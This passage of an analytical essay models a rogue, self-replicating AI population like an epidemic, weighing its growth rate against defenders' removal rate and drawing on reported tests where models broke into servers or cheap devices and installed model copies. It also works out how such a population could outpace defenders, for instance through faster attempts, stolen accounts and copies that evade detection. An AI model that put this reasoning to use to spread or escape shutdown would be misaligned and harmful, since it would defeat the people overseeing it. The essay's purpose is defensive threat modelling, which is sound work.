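The situation had worsened by the autumn. In *Swift and extensive Omicron outbreak in China after sudden exit*, Goldberg, Lin and colleagues (2023) estimate that infections grew at a rate of 0.15 per day between 28 October and 11 November 2022, doubling in less than five days. The government had not yet relaxed any controls, so the policy change cannot explain this growth.

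But it doesn't prove that the policy could not have been saved either. The Omicron outbreaks that the authorities had cleared earlier in the year initially grew at 0.19 to 0.45 per day, faster than the national rate in November. In November, however, the virus was spreading across the country at once, so the authorities could no longer concentrate on a few places.

We can't tell from the available data why it had spread so far. Newer versions of Omicron were circulating, and Goldberg and colleagues calculated that vaccine protection against infection had worn off almost completely. People or local officials may also have become less willing to enforce the rules after almost three years, but neither study measured that.

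The effect of the policy change is much clearer. After the government partially relaxed restrictions on 11 November, infections grew at about 0.17 per day. After it dropped nearly all restrictions on 7 December, the rate jumped to 0.42, which means infections doubled every 1.6 days. The virus and the population's immunity had barely changed since November, so almost all of this jump must come from dropping the restrictions. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that 97% of the population caught the virus in December. That figure depends heavily on one online survey, but they still get at least 90% under less favourable assumptions.

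*Feasible intervention combinations for achieving a safe exit of the Zero-COVID policy* attributes the decision both to Omicron's transmissibility, which had made complete control almost impossible, and to its milder illness, especially in vaccinated people, which had made control less necessary. The commentary *January 23* also cites the economic and social damage from long lockdowns in the largest cities. A government that weighs such damage against the benefits of control may stop before r passes the highest h it could reach, and an observer who sees only the surge afterwards will conclude that the virus had outgrown the programme.

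Official case numbers did not track any of this, because mass testing ended along with the other measures. Reported cases began to fall after 27 November, while the epidemic was speeding up.

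## Estimating growth and removal rates for rogue AI

Epidemiologists could estimate Omicron's growth rate by counting cases. Nobody appears to have found a self-sustaining rogue AI population, so any estimate of its growth rate r has to start from the steps by which one AI system sets up another. Laboratory tests in 2026 covered several of these steps, under conditions that favoured the AI. There is much less evidence on the removal rate h, because no defender has yet had to remove such a population.

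### Faster attempts against a fixed defence

Crawley and Tanaka give the growth rate as (κp − μ)/τ, where p is the success rate of attempts, κ is the number of systems each success adds, μ is the share of members lost during an attempt, and τ is the length of an attempt. The population grows when κp exceeds μ.

Crawley and Tanaka hold μ constant, but defenders who search on a schedule remove a certain share per day, however long an attempt takes. If they remove members at a rate h and there are no other losses, then

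μ = hτ

and the population grows when p is greater than hτ/κ.

Suppose h is 0.1 per day and each success adds one system. If an attempt takes five days, the population grows only if more than half of all attempts succeed. The required success rate falls to 10% if an attempt takes one day, and to about 1% if it takes two and a half hours. A model that works faster can therefore outgrow a fixed defence without getting any better at breaking into computers.

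Defenders who detect systems during an attempt are in a better position. If each attempt has a 10% chance of setting off an alarm that gets the system shut down, μ stays at 0.1 whether the attempt takes a week or an hour. Systems that try more often also get caught more often, so h rises with r until the defenders run out of staff to answer the alarms.

The number of systems each success adds, κ, can matter more than the success rate. If a stolen account pays for 20 systems, a 6% success rate adds 1.2 systems per attempt on average, while a 100% success rate with one system per success adds only 1. None of the tests below measures κ under realistic conditions.

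### The critical size for cooperating systems

So far each system has worked alone. In the cooperative version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, all N members work on a single attempt and share what they find, and a success adds κ systems for every member. A larger group searches more possibilities, so its chance of success rises with its size:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a test group with N_ref members, and β measures how much the group gains from cooperation. The population grows once p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which happens above a critical size of

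N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In the paper's example, a test group of 16 systems succeeds 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to grow, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group removes 2.4% of the remaining failures. To bring failures down from 90% to 80%, the group has to double almost five times, to about 463 systems. A laboratory that tested 16 systems would see the population shrink and might conclude that the model is safe, although a population of 500 such systems would grow.

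The next table varies one input at a time, on the assumption that all losses come from defenders who work at a constant rate per day.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Test group succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10% | about 90 |
| Attempts take a quarter less time | about 82 |
| Defenders remove 20% more per day | about 2,000 |

The critical size falls by four-fifths with a modest improvement in the model and more than quadruples with one in the defence. That sensitivity also makes it very hard to estimate. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on a software security test, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example above, the critical size is about 1,780 at the lower value and 88 at the higher. Each fit rests on three data points, and the test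 did not involve adding systems, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check.

The critical size also depends on how well a large group can coordinate. If all members report to one coordinator with limited capacity, adding members eventually stops helping. In a version of the example with this bottleneck, the critical size rises to about 550, and no population grows if β is below about 0.026. If members of a large group get in each other's way, there can also be an upper limit, as in another version where only populations between about 760 and 2,610 grow.

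Just above the critical size, growth is slow. In the original example with κ = 1, a population of 1,000 succeeds in 22% of its attempts and needs 20% to avoid shrinking, so it grows by about 2% over the length of an attempt. Defenders who notice at that point still have time to act.

OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka therefore recommend that developers gradually raise the number of agents in controlled environments and measure how the success rate changes.

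### Palisade's replication tests

The best public data on p come from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which reports more than 1,000 runs. An agent had to break into a server and set up a working copy of an AI model there. Palisade gave the same task to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

| Model | Release | Successful runs | Success rate |
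|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |

OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, and GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs.

The conditions were easy for the agents. The researchers deliberately put one simple weakness in each server, which was otherwise undefended. The agents had explicit instructions to replicate. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a freely downloadable Qwen model instead of copying themselves.

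The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%. Leaving refusals out makes sense for estimating r, because a population that is already spreading consists of systems that don't refuse. Refusals matter more for whether such a population gets started.

Breaking in was easier for the agents than setting up the copy. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the server in 64% of its runs but finished a working copy in 19%. When it also had to start the next attempt from the new copy, it succeeded in 2 of 32 runs (6%). Since a member of a rogue population must be able to help add others, 6% may be closer to p than 19%.

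### What a jump from 6% to 81% would mean

For example, if each attempt takes one day, each success adds one system, and there are no ordinary losses, then the daily growth rate r numerically equals p. Defenders need a removal rate above r.

| Success rate p | Removal rate h needed (per day) | Population doubling time without removal |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.06 | 11.6 days |
| 16% | 0.16 | 4.3 days |
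| 81% | 0.81 | 21 hours |
| 100% | 1.00 | 17 hours |

The required removal rate rises 13.5-fold between the first and third Claude models, which were released nine months apart. If r had doubled at a steady pace over that time, its doubling time D would have been about 2.4 months.

Increases in p alone cannot sustain that pace. For a model that already succeeds in 81% of attempts, raising the success rate to 100% would increase r by 23%, and any further increase would have to come from quicker attempts or more systems per success.

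This ceiling applies only to the kind of target Palisade used. Against well-defended servers, p may still be close to zero, with plenty of room to rise. A population that has used up the easy targets would have to attack those servers, so its success rate could fall at first even as the models improve.

The factor of 13.5 is imprecise because two successes in 36 runs are compatible with a true success rate between about 1.5% and 18%. The result also depends on the assumption that attempts end at random times. If every attempt took exactly one day, the required removal rate would rise about tenfold, from 0.058 to 0.59.

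### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

Palisade's models ran on processors that cost thousands of dollars each. Anthropic asked whether a population of models could run on household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) conclude in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from spreading on devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes.

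In one experiment, 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each jointly ran a model with 26 billion parameters. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, which is about 34,000 a day. A chatbot in a data centre can write that many in minutes.

In a separate experiment on copying, GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, had to spread an AI model across eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials. A Chinese report, 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that it reached seven in the fifth.

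The devices did not require a password, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 was also spreading a different model, with only eight billion parameters. The trials therefore do not show whether that small model could have continued the work without GLM-5.2. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them.

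So the models that can do the whole job are still too large for the devices. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Korea Times notes that the experiments did not show replication through commercial data centres.

Zhou and Freeman expect the population to double within days. This is a projection, but it can be roughly checked against some of their measurements. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that getting a smaller model to run on a new device took 28 to 51 hours, and a larger one 71 to 150 hours. This step succeeded 45% of the time at first, and between 61% and 84% of the time once copies passed notes to their successors.

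At the fast end, with 28 hours per attempt and a success rate of 84%, the population would double in about 23 hours. At the slow end, with 150 hours per attempt and a success rate of 45%, doubling would take almost ten days. This calculation combines results from different tests. It also leaves out the time to find and break into a device, and the failures along the way, so the real doubling time would be longer.

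Better hardware changes the estimated growth rate far more than a better model would. In one of Palisade's runs, a small Qwen model spread to three more servers, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of 54 minutes per server. If each attempt takes that long and succeeds 33% of the time, which was that model's success rate, a population would double in about two hours. This assumes that a vulnerable server with a suitable processor is always available, as it was in the test.

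Anthropic's figures also give an idea of the carrying capacity K. Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly Android TV boxes, would have had room for about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. According to Centrum.cz, those copies together would have had at most the computing power of about 40 high-end data-centre processors. A population that starts with one system and doubles every three days would reach 133,000 in about seven weeks if nothing slowed it down.

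### How long a system may survive

Defenders may find it easier to measure how long systems last than to estimate a removal rate. Removal exceeds growth when the mean survival time, 1/h, is less than 1/r. As the population doubling time is ln 2 / r, 1/r is about 1.44 doubling times, so

mean survival must stay below 1.44 population doubling times.

If the population doubles every three days, systems must survive for no more than 4.3 days on average to keep it from growing. If it doubles every 21 hours, as in the illustration with an 81% success rate, the limit is 30 hours.

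The rule is even simpler in terms of median survival time. At a constant removal rate, half of the systems are gone after 0.69 times the mean survival time, so defenders need to shut down at least half of all new systems within one doubling time.

The doubling time in this rule is the one the population would have without deliberate removal. If defenders measure it while they are already removing systems, they see only the remaining growth, and they have to increase removal by enough to cancel it.

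Defenders' records will usually understate how long rogue systems survive, because they include only the systems that defenders found. If a team catches nine out of ten systems after two days on average and never finds the tenth, its records will show a mean survival of two days. But if the hidden systems add others that hide equally well, that part of the population will keep growing as if there were no defenders.

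### A removal rate from the Mirai botnet

Mirai, a botnet of routers, cameras and other household devices, disrupted much of the internet in 2016. When an internet provider later quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

If infections disappear at a constant rate, these figures correspond to rates of 0.18 per day with quarantine and 0.096 without. The quarantine therefore added 0.084 per day, which is h. By the survival rule, this would hold down a population that otherwise doubles every 8.2 days or more slowly. A population growing at the faster end of the range that Anthropic's tests suggest would keep growing despite the quarantine.

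This estimate could be too high or too low. Other providers may do nothing, and a quarantine at one provider doesn't protect the customers of the others. But a provider that automated the process could act within hours.

A model split across several devices is also more fragile than Mirai was. If each of 15 TV boxes dropped out at Mirai's ordinary rate of 0.096 per day, the group would lose a box about every 17 hours, or four to nine boxes in the 71 to 150 hours it might take to set up a successor. It would need spare boxes and a way to add them while the model is running. One group may stop working when a single household unplugs its TV box, but the population has no central point to switch off, which is why Zhou and Freeman argue that such a replicator would be hard to stop.

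### What capability trends can tell defenders

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that a model can complete half the time. The growth rate r of a rogue population need not follow this time horizon, even if the horizon doubles at a steady pace, so the horizon's doubling time may not be a good estimate of D.

Suppose the odds of a successful attempt double every time the horizon doubles. A success rate p of 6% then rises to 11%, 20%, 34%, 51%, 67% and 80% over six doublings. The first doubling almost doubles p, while the sixth raises it by only a fifth. If the horizon doubled every four months, the rise from 6% to 80% would take two years, but in Palisade's tests Claude's success rate made the same rise in nine months. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an attempt takes on stolen hardware, ordinary losses,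 or κ.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured replication more directly by splitting it into tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which predates the 2026 tests, found that models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves and keep access to the machines. None of the seven models it tested could do every task.

AISI cautions that success on every part would not guarantee success on the whole. If replication takes five steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time. Raising the success rate on each step to 95%, an increase of less than a fifth, more than doubles p, to 77%.

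Some scores also count a task as passed if any one of several tries succeeds. In an earlier study with the same tasks, a pass meant at least one success in ten tries, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 task types. If the tries are independent, a 50% chance of passing means each try succeeds only about 7% of the time.

Test results also depend on computing budgets. Crawley and Tanaka cite AISI results in which the number of completed attack steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the tokens a model uses, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps. A system that produces 34,000 tokens a day can't make many of those increases.

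### The lag of open-weight models

A rogue population can install only models whose weights it can get. These are mostly open-weight models, which developers release for download and which tend to be less capable than the best commercial models. If open-weight models lag behind the best commercial ones by a constant amount, defenders have extra time before r reaches a given level, but r does not rise more slowly afterwards. If the lag shrinks, r rises faster than it would with the best commercial models. For example, if the lag falls from nine months to three over a year, the population gets 18 months of progress in 12, which shortens D by a third.

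On Palisade's test, the lag between closed and open-weight models was short but hard to express as a single number. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released about two months before Palisade published its results. Qwen's success rate was twice that of Claude Opus 4.5 but less than half that of Claude Opus 4.6.

The relevant lag is longer for a population on household devices, because only small models fit on them. A population that runs on stolen access to a commercial service may have no lag, but the company can cut it off. The lag shows only which model a population could be using. To estimate its growth rate, defenders would still have to find out how often that model succeeds and how quickly.

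### Objections to the replication tests

Security experts disagree about how much these experiments prove. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's post an interesting technical paper with "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration," according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He does not accept that running a small model on cheap televisions amounts to a security crisis.

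Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor who questioned whether the experiments showed full propagation, also objects that the network was simulated and the break-in trivial. Both points concern p, which would be lower on real devices. Yet he told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear. Mirai already ran on many kinds of device, but people had to adapt it to each new type of chip. If AI automates that work, he expects it to "change the economics between attackers and defenders" without doing anything fundamentally new. Attempts would then take less time and effort, so r could rise even if p stayed the same.

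Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, made a similar point about Palisade's test environments, which he compared to "soft jelly." He doubts the models would do as well in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also argues that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very conspicuous, as Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports. If so, every attempt carries a high risk of detection, and copying faster would not help the population avoid it.

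This objection is strong for large models spreading through company networks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the model Palisade's agents copied takes up about 119 gigabytes. The objection is much weaker for small models in private homes, because few households monitor their networks and a model with eight billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about four gigabytes, roughly as much as a film.

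Other sceptics have argued that AI models are too large to move around and would not find enough computing power. Anthropic's experiments with TV boxes address this objection, but models that fit on one cheap device are less capable, which lowers p, and models split across many devices are slow, which lengthens τ. Both changes reduce r, so a population on such devices might grow too slowly to make up for its ordinary losses, let alone deliberate removal.

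Palisade answers its critics that the trend matters more than the current limits, according to Live Science. The Claude results support this for easy targets. Nobody has run a comparable series of tests on harder targets, so we don't know whether p is rising as fast for them.

Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, disagrees with Anthropic mainly about timing. He told Engadget that he would have started to worry around the summer of 2027, about half a year later than Anthropic's projection, but added that Anthropic may know more about current research than he does. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, considers the scenario reasonable to study but warns against treating it as a prediction. She told Geo News that the likelihood is "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed."

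## How fast defender investment would have to grow

If the growth rate r of a rogue AI population keeps rising, defenders stay in control only if the removal rate h rises with it. They can raise h by spending more or by using tools that remove more systems for the same money. How much their spending has to grow depends on four numbers, and researchers have carefully measured only one of them.

### The keep-pace condition

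The derivation below is original, and nobody has tested it against data.

Let the capability of the available AI models grow at a rate a. Each time capability doubles, r rises by a factor of 2^ε. If ε is 1, r doubles too, and if ε is 0.5, it rises by 41%. On the other side, each doubling of the defenders' spending multiplies the removal rate by 2^φ, and improving tools raise it at a rate b even when spending stays the same. If spending grows at a rate s, then r grows at the rate εa and h grows at the rate b + φs. The safety margin h/r stays constant when the two rates are equal, which gives

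s = (εa − b)/φ

If capability doubles every four months, it doubles three times a year. With ε = 0.5, r then doubles 1.5 times a year, so its doubling time D is eight months. If tools don't improve (b = 0) and removal is proportional to spending (φ = 1), spending also has to double 1.5 times a year, which is annual growth by a factor of 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

| Capability doubles every | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
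|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times a year | 2.8 times a year | 8 times a year |
| 7 months | 1.3 times a year | 1.8 times a year | 3.3 times a year |

A programme that costs $10 million this year would need between $13 million and $80 million next year, depending on the cell.

The next table keeps capability doubling every four months and ε at 0.5, and varies the defenders' side.

| Defenders' tools | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 |
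|---|---|---|
| Do not improve | 2.8 times a year | 8 times a year |
| Double every two years | 2 times a year | 4 times a year |
| Double every year | 1.4 times a year | 2 times a year |
| Double every eight months | no growth needed | no growth needed |

If tools become twice as effective every year, the multiple by which defenders must increase their investment each year falls from 2.8 to 1.4. Halving φ squares the multiple. If tools improve at exactly the rate r, φ no longer matters, because defenders don't need extra money.

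Of the four parameters, only a is based on a long series of measurements, and those are of the length of tasks models can complete, not of replication. One competition and its follow-up give a rough idea of b. The values of ε and φ are guesses.

### How strongly r follows capability

The replication tests suggest that ε could lie outside the range in the first table. Claude's success rate on Palisade's easy servers rose fast enough to double r about every 2.4 months. If capability was doubling every four months at the time, ε was about 1.7, and defenders would have had to multiply their spending by 32 each year while that pace lasted.

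Crawley and Tanaka assume a much weaker response, in which success rises roughly with the logarithm of the work put into an attempt. They cite several measurements with this pattern, including a test in which success at reproducing software grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. If doubling a model's capability has the same effect as doubling the work, then with their example parameters it raises a success rate of 10% to about 12%, an ε of about 0.3. Starting from 50%, it adds about one percentage point, an ε of only about 0.03.

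ε is probably not a constant. It would be high while models are learning to complete the whole chain of steps against a given kind of target, and low before and after. It could rise again when models become good enough to attack a better-defended kind of target. If defenders use one value of ε for ten years, it will be wrong for most of that time, but they could still use the formula to plan a year or two ahead.

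### What security budgets are doing

Security spending is growing by about 12% a year. The research firm Gartner expects companies and governments to spend $247.5 billion on information security in 2026, 13.6% more than in 2025, and $276.1 billion in 2027, according to Software Strategies Blog. Gartner expects growth to slow every year after that, to 9.9% in 2030. Another research firm, IDC, forecasts higher spending of $308 billion in 2026 but similar growth of 11.8% (IT-Online's *Global security spend to top $300bn in 2026* (2026)).

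Even the lowest multiple in the first table, 1.3, is well above that. Security spending is also growing more slowly than IT spending as a whole. *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports Gartner's forecast that all IT spending will rise by 15% in 2027, to $7.35 trillion. Security's share of IT spending would fall from about 3.9% to 3.8%.

The forecasts have barely changed as AI models have improved. In September 2025, Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast*, expected spending of $244 billion in 2026, 1.4% less than Gartner's figure a year later. Between June and September 2026, a period that includes the attack on Hugging Face, Gartner raised its growth forecast for one of 41 categories. Software Strategies Blog reports that this was firewall equipment, and that Gartner raised it because many installed firewalls can't run new encryption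 algorithms. Budgets may take longer than those few months to react to incidents.

Some parts of the market are growing much faster. Gartner (2026) forecasts that spending on securing AI will grow by 83% in 2026 and 69% in 2027, when it reaches $4.8 billion. Growth of 1.7 times a year would be enough in the first table if ε is 0.25, but not if it is 0.5 or more. However, this spending is on software that helps organisations use their own AI safely, not on finding other people's AI. Forecasts for security services that use AI show even faster growth, from $364 million in 2024 to $59 billion in 2030, which means multiplying by 2.3 each year (Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s AI security forecast exposes 162x services growth*). Some of that growth presumably comes from adding AI to services that customers already buy.

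These figures show only what growth the security industry considers normal, and that fast growth is possible from a small base. None of them measures spending on removing rogue AI.

If a budget grows more slowly than the keep-pace condition requires, control doesn't fail at once. The safety margin shrinks, and it lasts for

T = ln(h/r) / (εa − b − φs)

where h and r are today's values. The next table applies this to a margin of 4, with capability doubling every four months, ε = 0.5 and φ = 1.

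| Yearly growth in spending | Tools do not improve | Tools double every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 months | 4 years |
| 12% | 18 months | 6 years |
| 69% | 32 months | never fails |

Removal eventually stops holding the population down, but ordinary budget growth of 12% a year delays that point. The delay is two months if removal tools don't improve, and almost two years if they double in effectiveness every year. A few per cent of budget growth matters only when removal capacity is already nearly keeping pace with the population.

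### AI-assisted defence

The best data on how fast defenders' tools can improve comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java software, as *SoK* (2026) describes.

In the August 2025 final, the systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 68%, according to DARPA, up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists lower shares for the final, 77% found and 61% patched. Both pairs fit the same counts, 54 found and 43 patched, if the first was calculated from 63 planted flaws and the second from 70.

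The share patched therefore rose about 2.7-fold in a year, which makes yearly doubling look modest. But these numbers are a poor basis for estimating b. The semifinal used five software projects and the final 28, so the two rounds may not have been equally hard. A share that has reached 68% also can't double again. Most importantly, the teams fixed flaws and did not hunt intruders, so their results bear on prevention. Nobody has published a comparable series for finding and shutting down systems that are already running.

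The tools took an average of 45 minutes per patch and cost about $152 per successful task, according to DARPA. The presentation lists total spending on computing and models as $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price, but the teams patched only 54 distinct flaws, including real ones. The successes must therefore include many repeats, and reports as well as patches. The contest spent about $6,600 per distinct flaw patched, though a defender who ran one system instead of seven would presumably pay less.

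The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about, 12 in Java and six in C. They patched 11, all in Java. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in prizes for doing the same with important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. That is at most about $17,000 in prize money per vulnerability.

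A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Hospitals and other health organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, while other sectors take 60 to 90 days, according to Jennifer Roberts of ARPA-H, the US health research agency, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If patching takes about 75 days, the middle of the range for other sectors, and writing the patch takes ten of them, then using AI to cut the writing to 45 minutes shortens the total by only 13%. For most owners, b depends mainly on how fast they test and install updates, and better models may hardly change that speed.

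Attackers can use the same tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that software for detecting vulnerabilities may help malicious actors find and exploit them too, and that the balance can shift in unpredictable ways. That makes it misleading to treat a and b as independent. If defenders' tools improve because the underlying models do, b equals δa, where δ is the defenders' counterpart of ε, and the condition becomes

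s = (ε − δ)a/φ

When δ is at least as large as ε, spending never has to grow, however fast models improve. When δ is smaller, slower model progress still reduces the spending growth required, but by less than it seems to, because the tools also improve more slowly. For example, if tools double yearly while capability doubles every four months, δ is one third. If capability slows to a doubling every seven months and δ stays the same, the tools slow to a doubling every 21 months, and the yearly spending multiple (with ε = 0.5) falls from 1.4 to 1.2. If the tools had kept doubling yearly, spending could have shrunk.

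### Diminishing returns

If φ is 1, doubling the money doubles the share removed. IDC mentions a persistent shortage of security staff, which pushes φ lower because part of a sudden budget increase would go into higher wages. Delays that more money can't shorten also lower φ.

For example, investigators may take 20 days on average to find a rogue system, and the hosting company may take another five to shut it down. A system then lasts 25 days on average, and h is 0.04 per day. Doubling the search effort shortens the search to ten days and raises h by 67%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.74. The next doubling raises h by 50%, and the one after that raises it by 33%, with φ falling to 0.42. More search effort can't raise h above 0.2 per day, because the shutdown still takes five days. To raise h further, investigators have to get hosting companies to act faster, perhaps by automating the shutdown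 process.

Economists usually start from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, who asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. In their model an attack succeeds with probability v if the firm adds no protection. In the simplest version of one formula, spending z lowers this to

v / (1 + z/c)

where c is the amount that halves the risk. With c at $100,000 and v at 80%, the first $100,000 lowers the risk by 40 percentage points and the second by 13. Going from 40% to 20% takes another $200,000, and from 20% to 10% another $400,000. In their second formula, v^(1 + z/c), every equal amount of money cuts the risk by the same proportion. If v is 50%, each $100,000 halves it. If v is 90%, halving takes about $660,000, so very exposed systems are expensive to protect.

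Both formulas have diminishing returns, but they differ in how fast spending must grow to keep up with improving attackers. Each time a firm wants to halve the risk again, it must roughly double its total spending under the first formula, but only add a fixed amount under the second. Gordon and Loeb chose the formulas for their simplicity and did not fit them to data, so the formulas can't be used to determine φ.

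Their better-known result concerns incentives. With either formula, a firm that weighs costs against benefits should spend no more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection. (The limit isn't universal. Under weaker assumptions, the best amount can approach the whole expected loss.)

Firms that follow this advice spend more as the threat grows, but their expected losses still rise. In the first formula, suppose c is $100,000, a breach is certain without protection, and the expected loss without protection is $400,000. The best choice is to spend $100,000, which leaves an expected loss of $200,000. If attackers become more active and the expected loss without protection quadruples to $1.6 million, the best choice is to triple spending to $300,000, and the remaining expected loss doubles to $400,000.

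That firm bears its own losses, but the owner of a TV box that helps run a rogue AI may lose little more than some electricity, and so has almost no reason to pay for protection. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. Their model therefore helps predict what private owners will do without a subsidy or a legal duty, but is little help in deciding what a government should spend.

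### When both sides grow

Under the keep-pace condition, doubling h offsets a doubling of r at any level. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show why real contests may not work that way. They examine what happens when attacker and defender increase their investments by the same proportion.

One of their examples is the search for zero-days, software flaws that the developers don't know about. A program has F flaws, and each side finds some at random. The attacker can use only those that the defender has missed, so an attacker who finds A flaws while the defender finds D can expect

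A × (1 − D/F)

usable ones. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 20, the attacker is left with 16. At 50 each, the attacker has 25. At 80 each the number is back to 16, and at 100 it is zero. More effort on both sides first favours the attacker, because the two rarely find the same flaws, and later the defender, who is running out of flaws to miss.

The pattern depends on whether defenders can cover everything, which they probably can't do against missiles. If each of ten missiles faces two interceptors that each hit 70% of the time, 0.9 missiles get through on average. With 100 missiles and 200 interceptors, the ratio is the same, but nine missiles get through on average and the damage is ten times as large.

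Removing rogue systems partly resembles both. In a closed population, only the ratio of h to r determines whether numbers rise or fall. But if a small fraction always escapes detection, ten times as many systems leave ten times as many survivors, as with the missiles, and any survivor may start the population again. Repairing flaws is more like the zero-day example, because defenders can at least finish.

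It is unclear whether AI brings software closer to that point. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated search to help attackers at first if everything else stays equal. But defenders gain if automated tools tend to find the same flaws, because defenders will already have fixed the ones attackers find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the benefit to defenders at high investment assumes companies do invest. A firm that spends nothing stays on the part of the curve where every improvement helps the attacker.

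### Preventing additions instead of removing members

Defenders can also leave h alone and bring r back down. Suppose that a population adds members in proportion to the number of openings it can use, such as unpatched flaws and weak passwords, and that ordinary losses are negligible. Closing a share x of the openings lowers r to r(1 − x), and the population stops growing when

x = 1 − h/r

If the removal rate h is 0.4 per month and the growth rate r has risen to 0.8, defenders regain control by closing half of the openings. They have to close 75% at r = 1.6 and 87.5% at r = 3.2. The required share is 1 − h/r, and epidemiologists use the same formula for the share of people to vaccinate. Ordinary losses make the task slightly easier. If r = 0.8 comes from additions of 0.9 and losses of 0.1, closing 44% is enough, instead of 50%.

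Each doubling of r halves the share of openings that defenders can leave open. Halving that share can have a very different cost from doubling removal, because removals must be paid for every month, whereas a closed opening usually stays closed. With 10,000 openings, the first halving means closing 5,000, the second 2,500 and the third 1,250. If each opening costs the same to close, the total cost falls with each halving. If the remaining openings cost twice as much to find and close after each halving, the total stays constant. A fixed prevention budget could then keep up with a growth rate that doubles at regular intervals, which fixed removal effort can't do.

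This no longer works if programmers keep adding new flaws at a constant rate, because the number open at any time is then that rate multiplied by the average time a flaw stays open. Each time r doubles, defenders have to halve that number by closing flaws twice as fast, so spending has to grow exponentially again unless tools improve.

Defenders may be able to make one large gain in speed, though. If health organisations patched within 75 days instead of 491, they would have about 85% fewer known flaws open at any moment. That would offset a 6.5-fold rise in r for a population on their machines.

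The formula's weak point is its assumption that fewer openings mean proportionally fewer successes, which is reasonable if a system tries targets at random. But a system that can scan thousands of machines in an hour moves on to the next open one, so closing the first half of the openings may do little, and most of the benefit comes when they become scarce. Better models can also exploit flaws that were too difficult for earlier ones, so machines that defenders had counted as safe may not be. Patches also don't help against an agent that pays for computing power with stolen money.

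Even so, prevention works against systems that defenders never find, which removal can't do, and this advantage doesn't depend on the formula.

### Is a small population cheap to police?

If the starting budget is small, the multiples in the first table take a few years longer to become a problem, and defenders could use those years to develop better tools. A programme that costs $1 million a year and grows 2.8-fold every year costs about $180 million after five years, which a large government could easily pay. After ten years it costs $33 billion, or 12% of the information security market that Gartner expects in 2027. If it grows eightfold every year, it reaches that amount in five years.

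A stronger version of the objection is that the cost need not rise at all if defenders keep the population small, because there are then few systems to remove. Suppose a population would die out if five new systems a month didn't arrive from outside. With r = 0.1 and h = 0.2 per month, it settles at 50 systems, and defenders remove ten a month. If r rises to 1.6 and h to 3.2, it settles at about three systems, and defenders still remove ten a month. As long as h is twice r, removals are twice the arrivals, whatever the growth rate.

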